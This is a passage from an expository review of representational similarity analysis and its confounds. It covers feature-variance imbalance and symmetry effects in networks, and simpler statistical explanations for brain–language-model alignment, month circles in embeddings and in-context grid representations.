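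The imbalance also distorts comparisons between systems. In the follow-up, a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Networks trained only on hard tasks could look more similar to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs than to one another.

Lampinen and colleagues found that networks trained on several easy tasks matched networks trained on several hard tasks better than the hard-task networks matched one another. This is a problem for noise ceilings based on agreement between subjects, because a model trained on the easy tasks could reach the ceiling without being able to do the hard ones. The variation between subjects that such a ceiling treats as noise may include different ways of computing the same thing.

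The difference in variance between the features does not show that one is more important than the other. One can still reasonably object to calling the difference a "bias", because it is a real property of the network and has real effects. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a new classifier on the network's activity, and both features predicted the correct label well, the classifier relied more on the easy one.

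There is also no obvious replacement for variance as a measure. Cosine distance gave qualitatively similar results to straight-line distance. A measure that ignored variance would give noise as much weight as signal, and most dimensions of the network's activity have no effect on its two answers. It is unknown whether brains have a similar imbalance, since they probably learn by different rules and also have to save energy.

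### One function, two geometries

The pixel networks had similar geometries despite using different features. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that two systems can also have different similarity matrices even when they encode the same information equally well.

Their simplest example has four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Each neuron has a preferred direction, and the four preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. A neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. In code A, the preferred directions are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. In code B, they are all turned by 45 degrees, to 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. The responses to four stimuli are:

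| Stimulus | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| 180° | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| 270° | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

Both codes identify the direction perfectly. We can recover it by adding one arrow per neuron, each pointing in the neuron's preferred direction with a length equal to its response. For the stimulus at 0°, code A has one arrow of length 1 pointing to 0°. Code B has two arrows of length 0.71, pointing to 45° and 315°, which add up to the same arrow.

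The distances differ, however. In code A, all four stimuli are 1.41 apart. In code B, neighbouring directions are 1 apart and opposite directions are 1.41 apart. A model matrix based on the angle between stimuli would correlate perfectly with code B but not at all with code A, where the distances do not vary. A researcher could conclude that only code B represents direction, although both do so equally well. The centred kernel alignment between the two codes is about 0.82, whereas identical geometries score 1.

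Turning all the preferred directions rotates the stimulus circle but not the activity patterns, because the neurons replace negative responses with zero. The distances between the patterns therefore change. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that such a change leaves performance the same on any task that respects the symmetry, if the readout changes to match. When a task treats all directions alike, nothing in the task makes training favour one code over the other.

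#### Why subtracting the input does not help

Subtracting input similarity, the correction proposed in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, does not remove this effect. Input similarity depends only on the angle between two stimuli, so the input similarity matrix is the same for both codes. Its coefficient is also the same. The correction therefore subtracts the same matrix from each code's similarity matrix and leaves the difference between the two unchanged.

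The four stimuli make this concrete. If we measure similarity with the dot product (multiplying matching entries and adding the results), the coefficient is 0.5 for both codes:

| Pair of stimuli | Input | Code A | Code B | A corrected | B corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stimulus with itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neighbouring directions | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Opposite directions | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

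The values for neighbouring directions still differ by 0.5 between the codes. The correction also makes the result harder to interpret in this example, because opposite directions now seem identical in code A and all four directions seem identical in code B.

#### How large the effect is

The effect shrinks quickly as the number of neurons grows. If each neuron responds to half the circle and the number of neurons n is a multiple of four, the similarity between neighbouring stimuli, relative to a stimulus's similarity with itself, varies across codes by

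Δ = (2/n) · tan(π/n).

This gives 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. The effect can still matter in a large network, though. It stays larger if each neuron responds to only a narrow range of directions. Training can also leave only a few neurons with distinct roles. In one simulation, 15 neurons ended up sharing four preferred directions. In another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons.

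Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. They estimated how far each network's set of preferred rotations was turned (its offset), and analysed the networks with 15 active neurons. The similarity between two test images varied with the offset (r = 0.76), but the reconstruction error did not (r = 0.03). The more two networks differed in offset, the lower their centred kernel alignment (r = −0.91). Networks with different geometries therefore reconstructed the images about equally well.

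The geometry of three standard pretrained image models also changed when the images were rotated. This is weaker evidence, because those models were trained on photographs, in which objects are usually upright, so rotation may matter to their task. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth do not claim that the geometries are functionally equivalent. They also note that researchers sometimes want to detect the difference between codes A and B, for example when asking whether each neuron responds to one direction or to a mixture.

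### Were these networks built to fool the method?

A defender of similarity analysis could object that these cases are too contrived to be much evidence about real research. The objection is strong against the pixel experiments that used the target geometry to position the confound. Ten pixel positions have 20 coordinates that a computer can adjust to match 45 distances, and nobody adjusts natural features this way. The objection is weaker against the experiment based on the category hierarchy, because natural features often follow categories too.

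The reply does not work well against the imbalance between easy and hard features, because ordinary training produced that imbalance without anyone aiming for it. The tasks were artificial, but they made the imbalance easier to measure by giving both features the same role. Lampinen and colleagues also cite similar findings in larger networks trained on more natural images. The reply is stronger against the symmetry example, because natural scenes have a clear up and down and many brain areas have far more than four neurons.

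Dujmović and colleagues aim their criticism mainly at comparisons between two complex systems, such as a network and a brain. They consider model matrices useful when each comes from an explicit hypothesis, such as a difference in brightness. This distinction helps, but the same confound can affect an explicit matrix. A matrix that separates living from inanimate things should fit the network whose pixels followed the category hierarchy, and a researcher could easily take this fit as evidence that the network responds to how animals look.

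None of these experiments estimates how often published studies make such mistakes. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations cannot show whether such confounds are present in existing datasets or responsible for existing results.

### Would better stimuli expose the problem?

Testing the pixel networks on images with the pixel removed or moved would immediately reveal the confound, because the match would disappear. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (DNN stands for deep neural network), Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) therefore call for experiments that manipulate images to remove such confounds.

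Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, cite a commentary by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, who report that similarity scores between networks and the brain fall greatly when researchers manipulate images on theoretical grounds. Such a fall shows that the original match depended on the choice of images, but it does not identify the confound. The manipulated images may also be unlike any the network was trained on.

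Testing many different sets of images can reveal a modulation effect even when its cause is unknown. Finding the cause is harder, because a photograph has very many features and combinations of features. The reply is therefore strongest for simple, controlled stimuli and weakest for the natural photographs used in many comparisons with the brain.

Changing the stimuli can also make a hard feature easier to detect. Suppose a researcher has found the easy feature and uses only stimuli that have the same value of it. The easy feature then contributes no variance, and the hard feature's share rises from 5 to about 10 per cent if nothing else changes. The researcher still has to guess what the hard feature is before writing a model matrix for it.

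A wider range of stimuli does not by itself solve the symmetry problem, because codes A and B differ however many directions the researcher tests. A researcher who knows that the stimuli lie on a circle can shift the directions for one code and check whether the matrices then agree. Shifting code B by 45 degrees makes it identical to code A. There is no established way to make this check when the researcher does not know which symmetry the stimuli have.

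## Meaning or simpler statistics in language models

A language model trained on ordinary text comes with no list of the features it uses. So when researchers find that its activity resembles a brain's, or that it arranges the months in a circle, they can only test whether something simpler than meaning explains the result. They have done this for four kinds of finding, with varying thoroughness.

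### The match between language models and the brain

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models predicted three sets of brain recordings. The best was GPT2-XL, a model trained to predict the next word. On one dataset it accounted for all the variance not due to noise, and the researchers took this as evidence that the brain may also be optimised to predict upcoming words. Untrained models also predicted the recordings well, which led to speculation that the transformer architecture itself makes a network's computations more brain-like.

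In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same recordings. They focused on one dataset, in which people read short passages in a scanner that took one scan after each sentence. The first of its two experiments had 384 sentences and nine participants, and the second had 243 sentences and six participants.

Earlier studies had assigned these sentences at random to training and test sets. The second sentence of a passage could therefore be in the test set while the first and third were in the training set. The signal in brain scans changes slowly, so a regression could predict the response to the second sentence from the responses to its neighbours. To measure this effect, Feghhi and colleagues built features that encode only which passage a sentence belongs to and how close it is to the others in that passage. These features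 predicted the recordings better than GPT2-XL did. They accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variance GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 62.7 per cent in the second.

Keeping each passage entirely within the training set or the test set nearly reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. Middle layers then predicted best, whereas early and late layers had predicted best with random splits. Across layers, scores from the two kinds of split correlated at −0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second. Any conclusion from the random splits about which layers are most like the brain would therefore have been wrong.

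With whole passages, the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage accounted for 98.4 per cent of the variance the untrained network explained in the first experiment and 100 per cent in the second. After correction for multiple tests, adding the untrained network to these two features did not significantly improve the prediction for any voxel.

Even an untrained network with random weights can reflect a sentence's position in its passage and its length. GPT2-XL adds a vector to each token based on the token's position in the text. Even when these vectors are random, sentences at the same position in their passages receive similar ones. Length also affects the result because Feghhi and colleagues summed the activity over all the tokens in a sentence. A function in the network turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average more than zero, so each token tends to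 increase the total. If each token adds 0.2, for example, a 5-token sentence sums to 1 and a 15-token sentence sums to 3.

The trained network was harder to explain away. The table shows how much of the variance GPT2-XL explained was also explained by simpler features, as Feghhi and colleagues added them one set at a time:

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
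| Adding static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Adding word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Adding sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

A static word embedding is a single vector for each word, whatever the context. These embeddings contain a good deal of information about meaning, so the 81 to 90 per cent of the match explained in the second row can't all be attributed to simple statistics. Length and position, which contain almost no information about meaning, account for 39 and 61 per cent, and word embeddings add another 42 and 29 points. The result is therefore mainly evidence against the idea that the match depends on how GPT2-XL combines words in context. It is weaker evidence against a role for word meaning, especially since any variance that meaning shares with length or position counts here as length or position.

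These are also shares of a small total. GPT2-XL on its own explained 3.2 per cent of the variance in the first experiment and 3.7 per cent in the second, before any correction for noise.

In the second dataset, five people with electrodes on the brain read 52 sentences of eight words each. A word's position in its sentence accounted for 81.6 per cent of what the trained network explained, and the untrained network added nothing significant. But earlier work on these recordings linked the positional signal to how readers build up a sentence's meaning, so controlling for position could remove part of a real response to meaning. In the third dataset, where people listened to stories, GPT2-XL predicted no better than chance once the researchers kept whole stories together.

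All three datasets are small. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between simple and complex features may be much larger in datasets with more recordings per person.

### Partitioning the match with semantic features

*Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* uses such a dataset, with scans of seven people listening to autobiographical stories. The researchers held out a whole story for testing, which avoids the problem with random splits. They compared the language model LLaMA2-7B with 65 semantic properties, such as "face", "music", "duration" and "fearful". Four language models scored every content word in context on these properties.

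| Part | Share of total variance | Share of what LLaMA2-7B explains |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by LLaMA2-7B and the semantic properties | 2.8% | 71% |
| LLaMA2-7B only | 1.1% | 29% |
| Semantic properties only | 0.07% | – |

LLaMA2-7B also explained nearly everything that the semantic properties explained. The 29 per cent that only LLaMA2-7B explained may partly come from its longer context, because it had access to at least 256 preceding words while the semantic scores used a window of ten tokens.

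The shared part is spread over many properties. Removing any one of them reduced it by at most about 3 per cent. Removing the 20 with the largest individual effects reduced it by 27 per cent, although those individual effects add up to only 17 per cent. The properties are correlated, so when only one is removed, others partly make up for it.

The 71 per cent is consistent with a semantic explanation, but the partition doesn't include a low-level model, such as one based on length, position or the speaker's word rate. Word rate could matter because the researchers added up the scores of all the words spoken during each scan, so the totals tend to rise when the speaker talks faster. They found that word rate raised the correlations among the 65 properties. The features from LLaMA2-7B probably reflect word rate too, because the researchers aligned them with the scans in the same way. If so,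 some of the shared variance comes from the number of words rather than their meaning, and adding word rate as a third model would show how much.

*Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues, 2026) included low-level features as competing explanations in a similar analysis of three speech models. The study used electrode recordings from nine patients with epilepsy who listened to 30 minutes of a podcast. The simple features described the sound itself, whether anyone was speaking, the speech sounds, the grammar and the meaning of each word. The meaning features were GPT-4's answers to 56 yes-or-no questions about every word.

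Together, these features accounted for nearly all the variance that the early layers of the speech models explained, and for a large majority of what the later layers explained. Controlling for these low-level features reduced the semantic contribution, but the speech models and the semantic features still shared some variance that the controls could not explain. This remaining variance grew with the size of the model and the amount of preceding speech it received.

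### Text embeddings as models of visual cortex

Language models that have never processed images can predict the visual cortex's response to an image from its caption. Because the caption describes what is in the image, a natural conclusion is that high-level visual areas represent the image's meaning.

Bavaresco and colleagues compared how well caption embeddings and image features from two kinds of vision model predicted eight people's brain responses to 906 photographs. In areas that respond strongly to faces, bodies or places, the best caption embeddings predicted individual voxels only slightly worse than the image features did. With RSA, the best caption embeddings and the best image features fitted the responses about equally well. The same people had also arranged 100 of the photographs by similarity, and some caption embeddings fitted these arrangements better than any of the image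 features did.

The main control varied the captions and the language model independently. With the same captions, models tuned to place texts with similar meanings close together fitted the brain data better than models trained only to predict the next word. This suggests that the caption's meaning matters, not just its wording. The result does not separate meaning from appearance, though, because a model that represents a sentence well also represents the colours and shapes it mentions, and the longer captions contained many such details.

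Captions and image features could have similar scores yet explain different parts of the activity. Bavaresco and colleagues compared the scores without fitting a joint model, so it is unknown how much of the explained variance the two share.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* includes joint models. The researchers gave the language model LLaMA3-70B a definition of each of 720 objects, such as "Earth's natural satellite" for the moon, and recorded its activity just before it named the object. They used this activity to predict brain scans of three people who had seen about 12 photographs of each object, averaging the scans over each object's photographs. The model's activity predicted brain activity in many high-level visual areas. The researchers present this as support for the idea that the model's concepts are biologically plausible.

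The researchers then partitioned the variance between the language model and several other models. One was a set of 66 dimensions derived from 4.1 million human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. These dimensions and the language model explained much of the same variance, particularly in high-level visual areas. The language model uniquely explained a modest amount, mainly in those areas, while the human dimensions uniquely explained more in the earliest visual areas, including V1. Static word embeddings explained little beyond what the language model did.

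#### Two partitions of the same scans

The researchers calculated these parts in two ways. The first was the usual subtraction of regression fits, after reducing the language model's activity to the same number of dimensions as its rival. The second used residuals of both the activity and the scans, without reducing the dimensions. The researchers describe the two sets of results as "qualitatively similar" and show them as brain maps for each participant, but give no overall figures for how closely the sizes of the parts matched.

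Because the two methods agree, the pattern is less likely to come from the part of a confound that ridge residuals can retain, a problem Schultheiß and colleagues found. The accepted manuscript also seems to contain an error in its formula for the first method. It defines the unique part of model A as the joint fit minus the fit of A, but that difference is what model B adds. If the analysis had followed the printed formula, the maps for the two models would be swapped. The second method does not use this formula, so its similar maps suggest that the error is only in the text.

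However, both partitions used the same scans and the same competing models, none of which was purely a low-level visual model. The human dimensions include colour and shape as well as kinds of object. The language model also predicted some activity in V1, which the paper attributes to visual information that can be inferred from language. Another possible explanation is that objects of the same kind share simple visual statistics, which is how Lescroart and colleagues explained the apparent object preferences they found in V1.

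The language model's failures are better evidence for a semantic explanation. When the researchers predicted each human dimension from the model's activity, the predictions were good for dimensions such as "animal-related" and "food-related" but worst for colour, followed by texture and shape. The model also had its highest error rates on the odd-one-out task when people had chosen by colour. Its match with the brain therefore probably depends more on what kind of thing an object is than on its surface appearance, although variance partitioning with a model of colour and texture would test this more directly.

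### Circles of months and lines of years

In a language model's activity, the twelve months form a circle in calendar order, and historical years form a curved line. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that both shapes can follow from how often words appear near each other, so the shapes alone are not enough to conclude that the model has learned how calendars work.

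The derivation starts with a table that has one row and one column per word. Let P(i,j) be the probability that words i and j occur close together, and P(i) and P(j) their individual probabilities. Each cell of the table is

M(i,j) = [P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)].

The value is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and about 0.67 if they occur together twice as often as that. Embedding methods such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximately reproduce this table.

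Wikipedia's text has a symmetry in that the value for two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January and March should therefore have about the same value as June and August.

Four seasons are enough to see why this produces a circle. Suppose the value is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. With the seasons in order, the rows of the table are

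(1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5), (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5, 1, 0.5), (0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 1).

Each row is the previous one shifted by one place. Multiplying such a table by a wave returns the same wave at a different size. For example, the wave (1, 0, −1, 0), which completes one cycle per year, comes back multiplied by 0.8. So does (0, 1, 0, −1), while the faster wave (1, −1, 1, −1) comes back multiplied by 0.2. These waves are the table's eigenvectors, and they supply the coordinates of the word vectors. To get the coordinates, we scale each wave to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its factor:

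| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First yearly wave | 0.63 | 0 | −0.63 | 0 |
| Second yearly wave | 0 | 0.63 | 0 | −0.63 |
| Faster wave | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0.22 | −0.22 |

(There is also a constant wave, but it is the same for every season, so subtracting the average removes it.) The first two coordinates place the seasons evenly around a circle. The third raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. Three-dimensional plots of the months show the same saddle.

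The circle dominates because slow waves are larger than fast ones. On Wikipedia, the values fall off roughly exponentially as months get further apart. For many evenly spaced words, the size of the wave with n cycles per year is then proportional to

√[2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)],

where σ is the distance over which the values fall off, on a scale where the year has length 2. If σ is 1, the yearly waves have 3.7 times the variance of the twice-yearly ones.

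Years do not wrap around, so their waves need not complete a whole number of cycles. The slowest wave runs from one end of the period to the other and the next slowest bends back, so plotting the two together gives an open curve. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, the curve has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that the symmetry partly breaks down.

The predicted shapes resemble those in the Wikipedia embeddings and in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves well but usually not their absolute sizes.

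#### Removing the pairs of months

If the circle existed only because texts mention neighbouring months together, removing those pairs should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they actually set every month–month cell in the co-occurrence table to 0, the value expected by chance. They then computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the original month–month values, which were not used to compute the new embeddings.

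The information came from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" more often near "August". Thousands of such words make the seasonal waves very strong, while the edit changed only 144 cells. Embeddings with far fewer dimensions than there are words keep only the strongest patterns in the table, so they retain the seasonal waves but not the edit. In the simplest version of the theory, if there were as many dimensions as words, the dot products would reproduce the zeros and the circle would disappear.

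Karkada and colleagues checked this explanation by computing embeddings from much smaller tables. The months still came out in order when the table included only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, but not when the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words.

The test therefore counts against the simplest statistical explanation, that months are close because they appear in the same sentences. A wider explanation, based on how months co-occur with all other words, is still possible. But it depends on a hidden variable that affects the whole vocabulary, the time of year. The statistics therefore explain where the circle comes from, but they don't provide an alternative to time of year as the property behind it.

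This evidence is strongest for word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues did not retrain a language model on edited text, so the evidence for language models is the similarity of the shapes. Language models can also use context to tell a word's meanings apart, which a table of word pairs cannot do. In the Wikipedia embeddings, "May" falls off the circle of months because it is also a verb. In Gemma, this distortion fades in later layers when the prompt makes clear that "May" means the month.

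Karkada and colleagues also found a simpler confound in how Gemma splits text into tokens. For 48 US states, the strongest direction of variation reflected whether a state's name has two tokens, as "New York" and "West Virginia" do. They left this direction out before comparing the rest with a map. A researcher who compared the full distance matrix for the states with geography would need a nuisance matrix for the number of tokens. Years that share their last digits also had similar activity, because Gemma processes numbers one digit at a time.

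### Vocabulary embeddings during training

A language model starts with a table of vectors, one for each token in its vocabulary. Before training, these vectors are random. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) used RSA to track the distances between these vectors across 153 saved versions of the model Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B.

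Papadimitriou and Prince measured meaning with two sets of human ratings of word pairs and the distances between GloVe embeddings. For grammar, they built model matrices from parts of speech, dictionary tags such as "transitive", and classes of verbs that take the same kinds of arguments. In Pythia, the match with the semantic measures was close to its final level within the first 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. Most of the syntactic matches peaked after about 15 per cent of training and then fell slightly. They conclude that the vocabulary becomes organised around linguistic structure early in training.

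To check whether any consistent grouping of words would fit, they made a matrix with the same number and sizes of classes as the verb matrix, but assigned words to the classes at random. They also repeated the semantic comparisons with straight-line and cosine distance to check whether the choice of distance measure mattered, and the results were nearly identical.

Spelling is an unlikely confound here, because each token has its own row in the table and the model has no direct access to its letters. Word frequency is a more serious concern. Papadimitriou and Prince built matrices for it but did not control for them in the semantic and syntactic comparisons. However, words with similar frequency ranks moved closer together throughout training, long after the semantic match had levelled off, so frequency is unlikely to explain the whole semantic result.

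Word frequency could still explain much of the fit between parts of speech and the embeddings. Function words such as "the" and "of" are both a grammatical group and among the most frequent words. Suppose that parts of speech fit the embeddings at 0.10, frequency fits them at 0.20, and the part-of-speech and frequency matrices correlate at 0.30. Frequency alone would then produce a part-of-speech fit of 0.06, and the partial correlation for parts of speech would be only 0.04. Papadimitriou and Prince acknowledge that they cannot separate frequency from some of the other properties. A partial correlation using the matrices they already have would be a useful first step, as would random verb classes matched for frequency.

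The semantic result has some additional support. At the end of training, Pythia's distances correlated at 0.56 with ratings of pairs that are alike, such as "car" and "truck", but at only 0.21 with ratings of pairs that are merely related, such as "car" and "road". For GloVe, the values were 0.59 and 0.50. Words appearing in texts on the same topic therefore cannot explain most of Pythia's match. But words like "car" and "truck" can also replace each other in many sentences, so part of the match may reflect how words are used grammatically.

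Some of the final geometry is left over from the words' random starting positions and has nothing to do with language. Among the 1,000 most frequent words, only the top 100 lost all trace of those positions. The distances between the others still correlated with their distances before training.

### Where a simple control changed the answer

| First attribution | Simpler rival tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
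| The transformer architecture is brain-like | Sentence length and position | Overturned |
| GPT2-XL matches the brain because of how it processes words in context | Length, position and static word embeddings | Reduced by 81 to 90% |
| Speech models match the brain partly through meaning | Sound, speech sounds and grammar | Reduced, but a semantic part remains |
| LLaMA2-7B matches the brain through meaning | None | Still standing |
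| Text embeddings match visual cortex through meaning | No purely low-level visual model | Still standing |
| The circle of months reflects the time of year | Months that appear together | Still standing |
| Vocabulary embeddings reflect meaning and grammar | Random classes, but not frequency | Still standing |

The remaining attributions are not equally well supported. The circle of months remained when researchers removed the statistic that seemed most likely to explain it. No one has yet tested the other three attributions against their most obvious alternative explanations, which are word rate, a model of colour and texture, and word frequency. In the brain recordings, controls of this kind greatly reduced what researchers could attribute to language processing, so these three attributions should remain provisional until someone runs the missing comparisons.

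## What a winning description shows about content

If a semantic model still explains a reliable unique share of the variance after every known control, the researcher can say that the geometry has structure that the semantic model predicts and the tested rivals do not. Saying that the system represents meaning is a stronger claim. It depends on whether the controls were the right ones, what connects the structure to the things it is supposed to be about, and whether the system uses the structure for anything.

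### When the confound is a step on the way

Earlier sections treated appearance as something to remove before looking for meaning. But the brain can only find out what a photograph shows from how the photograph looks. Compare two causal diagrams:

- Appearance only: category → appearance → activity
- Appearance as a step: category → appearance → inferred category → activity

In the first diagram, what a thing is affects how it looks, and the brain area registers the look. In the second, the brain works out from the look what kind of thing it is, and the area's activity depends on that inference. If all the relations are linear, the correlation between two ends of a chain is the product of the correlations along it:

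| | Appearance only | Appearance as a step |
|---|---|---|
| Category and appearance | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Appearance and inferred category | – | 0.8 |
| Inferred category and activity | – | 0.625 |
| Appearance and activity | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 |
| Category and activity | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Category and activity, controlling for appearance | 0 | 0 |

The researcher can measure category, appearance and activity, but not the inferred category, so the data are identical under both diagrams. Controlling for appearance correctly rules out a semantic explanation in the first case, but in the second it removes the area's real semantic structure.

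The problem does not depend on these numbers. An area's response to a picture depends only on the picture, the viewer's state and noise, so a control that captured everything visual would remove any semantic effect. If a semantic contribution remains after a visual control, either the control left out a visual feature, such as the snake's eyes, or the area combines features in a way that the control does not. For example, the area might respond only when eyes and legs occur together, which is closer to what people mean by recognising an animal.

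Roskies (2021), in *Representational similarity analysis in neuroimaging*, describes complex semantic properties as emerging in higher visual areas through repeated transformation of simpler ones. On that view, a control for low-level structure should describe the stimulus or an early stage of processing, not a late network layer.

Comparing stages of visual processing can be more informative than controlling for one of them. Roskies gives the example of faces, which form no cluster in early visual cortex but form one further along the pathway. At a still later stage, the similarities for individual faces stay the same when the head turns. The brain has probably computed identity somewhere in between. Researchers can also present the same meaning in different forms. If the written word "hairdryer" and a photograph of one produce similar activity, the look of the photograph cannot explain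 the similarity.

### Where a structure comes from and what it is about

For language models, the alternative explanation to meaning is often a statistic of the training text. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained regressions to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from the activity of the language model Llama-2. They took the regressions' success as evidence that the model had learned more than superficial statistics.

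Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word embeddings, averaging the vectors of the words in each name. The averaged vectors predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with 0.42 to 0.57, compared with the 0.88 to 0.91 that Gurnee and Tegmark reported for Llama-2. Embeddings that give each Wikipedia article its own vector closed most of the gap and matched a seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 on year of death.

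The same approach worked for inner states. Static embeddings gave sentences about pain a higher score than closely matched controls in 85 to 88 per cent of pairs. They also identified emotions in stories whose writer was told never to name the emotion. Barenholtz concludes that decoding a property from a model's activity does not show that the model represents it, because fixed word associations may already carry the information.

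A thought experiment from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad supports this view. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can learn which strings of characters go with which others, but apparently not what any of them refers to. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that language models can escape this problem. In their view, what a vector is about depends on the causal history that connects it to the world, and some models have a suitable history, particularly those whose training included people's ratings of their answers. They argue that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They claim only that such models' internal states can refer, not that the models understand anything.

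In either case, explaining where a structure came from does not settle what it is about. A person who has learned about Lisbon entirely from books still has beliefs about Lisbon. A model can also learn about the world through word statistics, as with the circle of months, where the month names co-occur as they do because of the seasons.

Knowing the structure's origin helps to predict where it will fail. Places in one country share a language and institutions, so word associations should put a town in the right country but give little information about its position within it. If 90 per cent of the variance in latitude lay between countries, a model could reach an R² of 0.9 by giving every town its country's average latitude, with no information about whether Marseille is south of Paris. Barenholtz therefore checked how well the representations ordered places within countries and people within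 centuries. All of them did poorly, including those of the language models, whose advantage lay mostly in choosing the right country or century. This result is better evidence against a detailed internal map than the success of static embeddings, because it concerns what the structure contains rather than how it arose.

Barenholtz leaves aside evidence about whether models use these structures. Karkada and colleagues consider such representations important because the model uses their geometry in its computations.

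### A graph traced in the prompt

Researchers have studied the use of a geometry most closely in an artificial task. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words from a random walk between neighbouring words on the grid. They never gave it the grid, but after enough steps the model's average activity for the 16 words formed a grid too.

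The new layout could override the words' usual meanings. When the words were arranged on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but on opposite sides of the ring in a later one. When the days of the week were arranged in a scrambled order, the normal weekly circle stayed in the two strongest directions of variation, and the new ring appeared in the next two.

To follow the change, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between the activity patterns of neighbouring words. This total reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting valid next words. They concluded that the model reorganises its representations to fit the graph, which allows it to do the task. They also showed that simply remembering which words had already appeared could not explain how accuracy rose.

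*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation based on copying. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the list, the model can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. This always gives a valid answer because consecutive words are neighbours. Two kinds of attention head, the components that move information between positions in a text, do this copying. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's activity. Induction heads use this information to find which word followed the current word earlier.

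The first kind of head could also produce the layout. Take a ring of ten words with unrelated vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and add to each vector the average of its two neighbours' vectors. The squared distances become:

| Steps apart on the ring | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 or more | 2 | 3 |

One round of mixing puts neighbours close together, although nothing in the calculation represents the whole ring. Arditi applied the same mixing to random vectors for the 16 grid words and recovered a clear grid.

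Switching off heads in the real model gave further support to the mixing account. The model normally put about 90 per cent of its probability on valid neighbours. This fell to about 40 per cent without the 32 strongest induction heads and 30 per cent without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, but only to 85 per cent without 32 random heads. Removing the previous-token heads broke up the grid, but removing the induction heads did not, so a model can have the geometry and still do the task badly. Arditi acknowledges that the mixing account does not explain why the grid takes so long to appear, since previous-token heads are active from the start.

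### Does the model use the layout?

In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome removed the three directions of activity that contained most of the grid. Accuracy fell from 89 to 70 per cent, while removing three random directions had no effect. The grid layout, or something else in the same directions, therefore contributes to the predictions. But copying also requires each word's activity to contain information about the word before it, and under the mixing account, that information lies in the same three directions. The drop in accuracy could therefore come from losing the layout or from losing the information needed for copying.

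In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for copying by varying whether the exact test walk, five words long on a six-by-six grid, had appeared earlier in the prompt. This made almost no difference to the scores of valid neighbours, which counts against copying whole sequences but not against copying pairs of neighbouring words. The grid has 120 possible steps from one word to a neighbour, so a walk of about 1,000 words contains each step about eight times on average, and one more occurrence should hardly matter.

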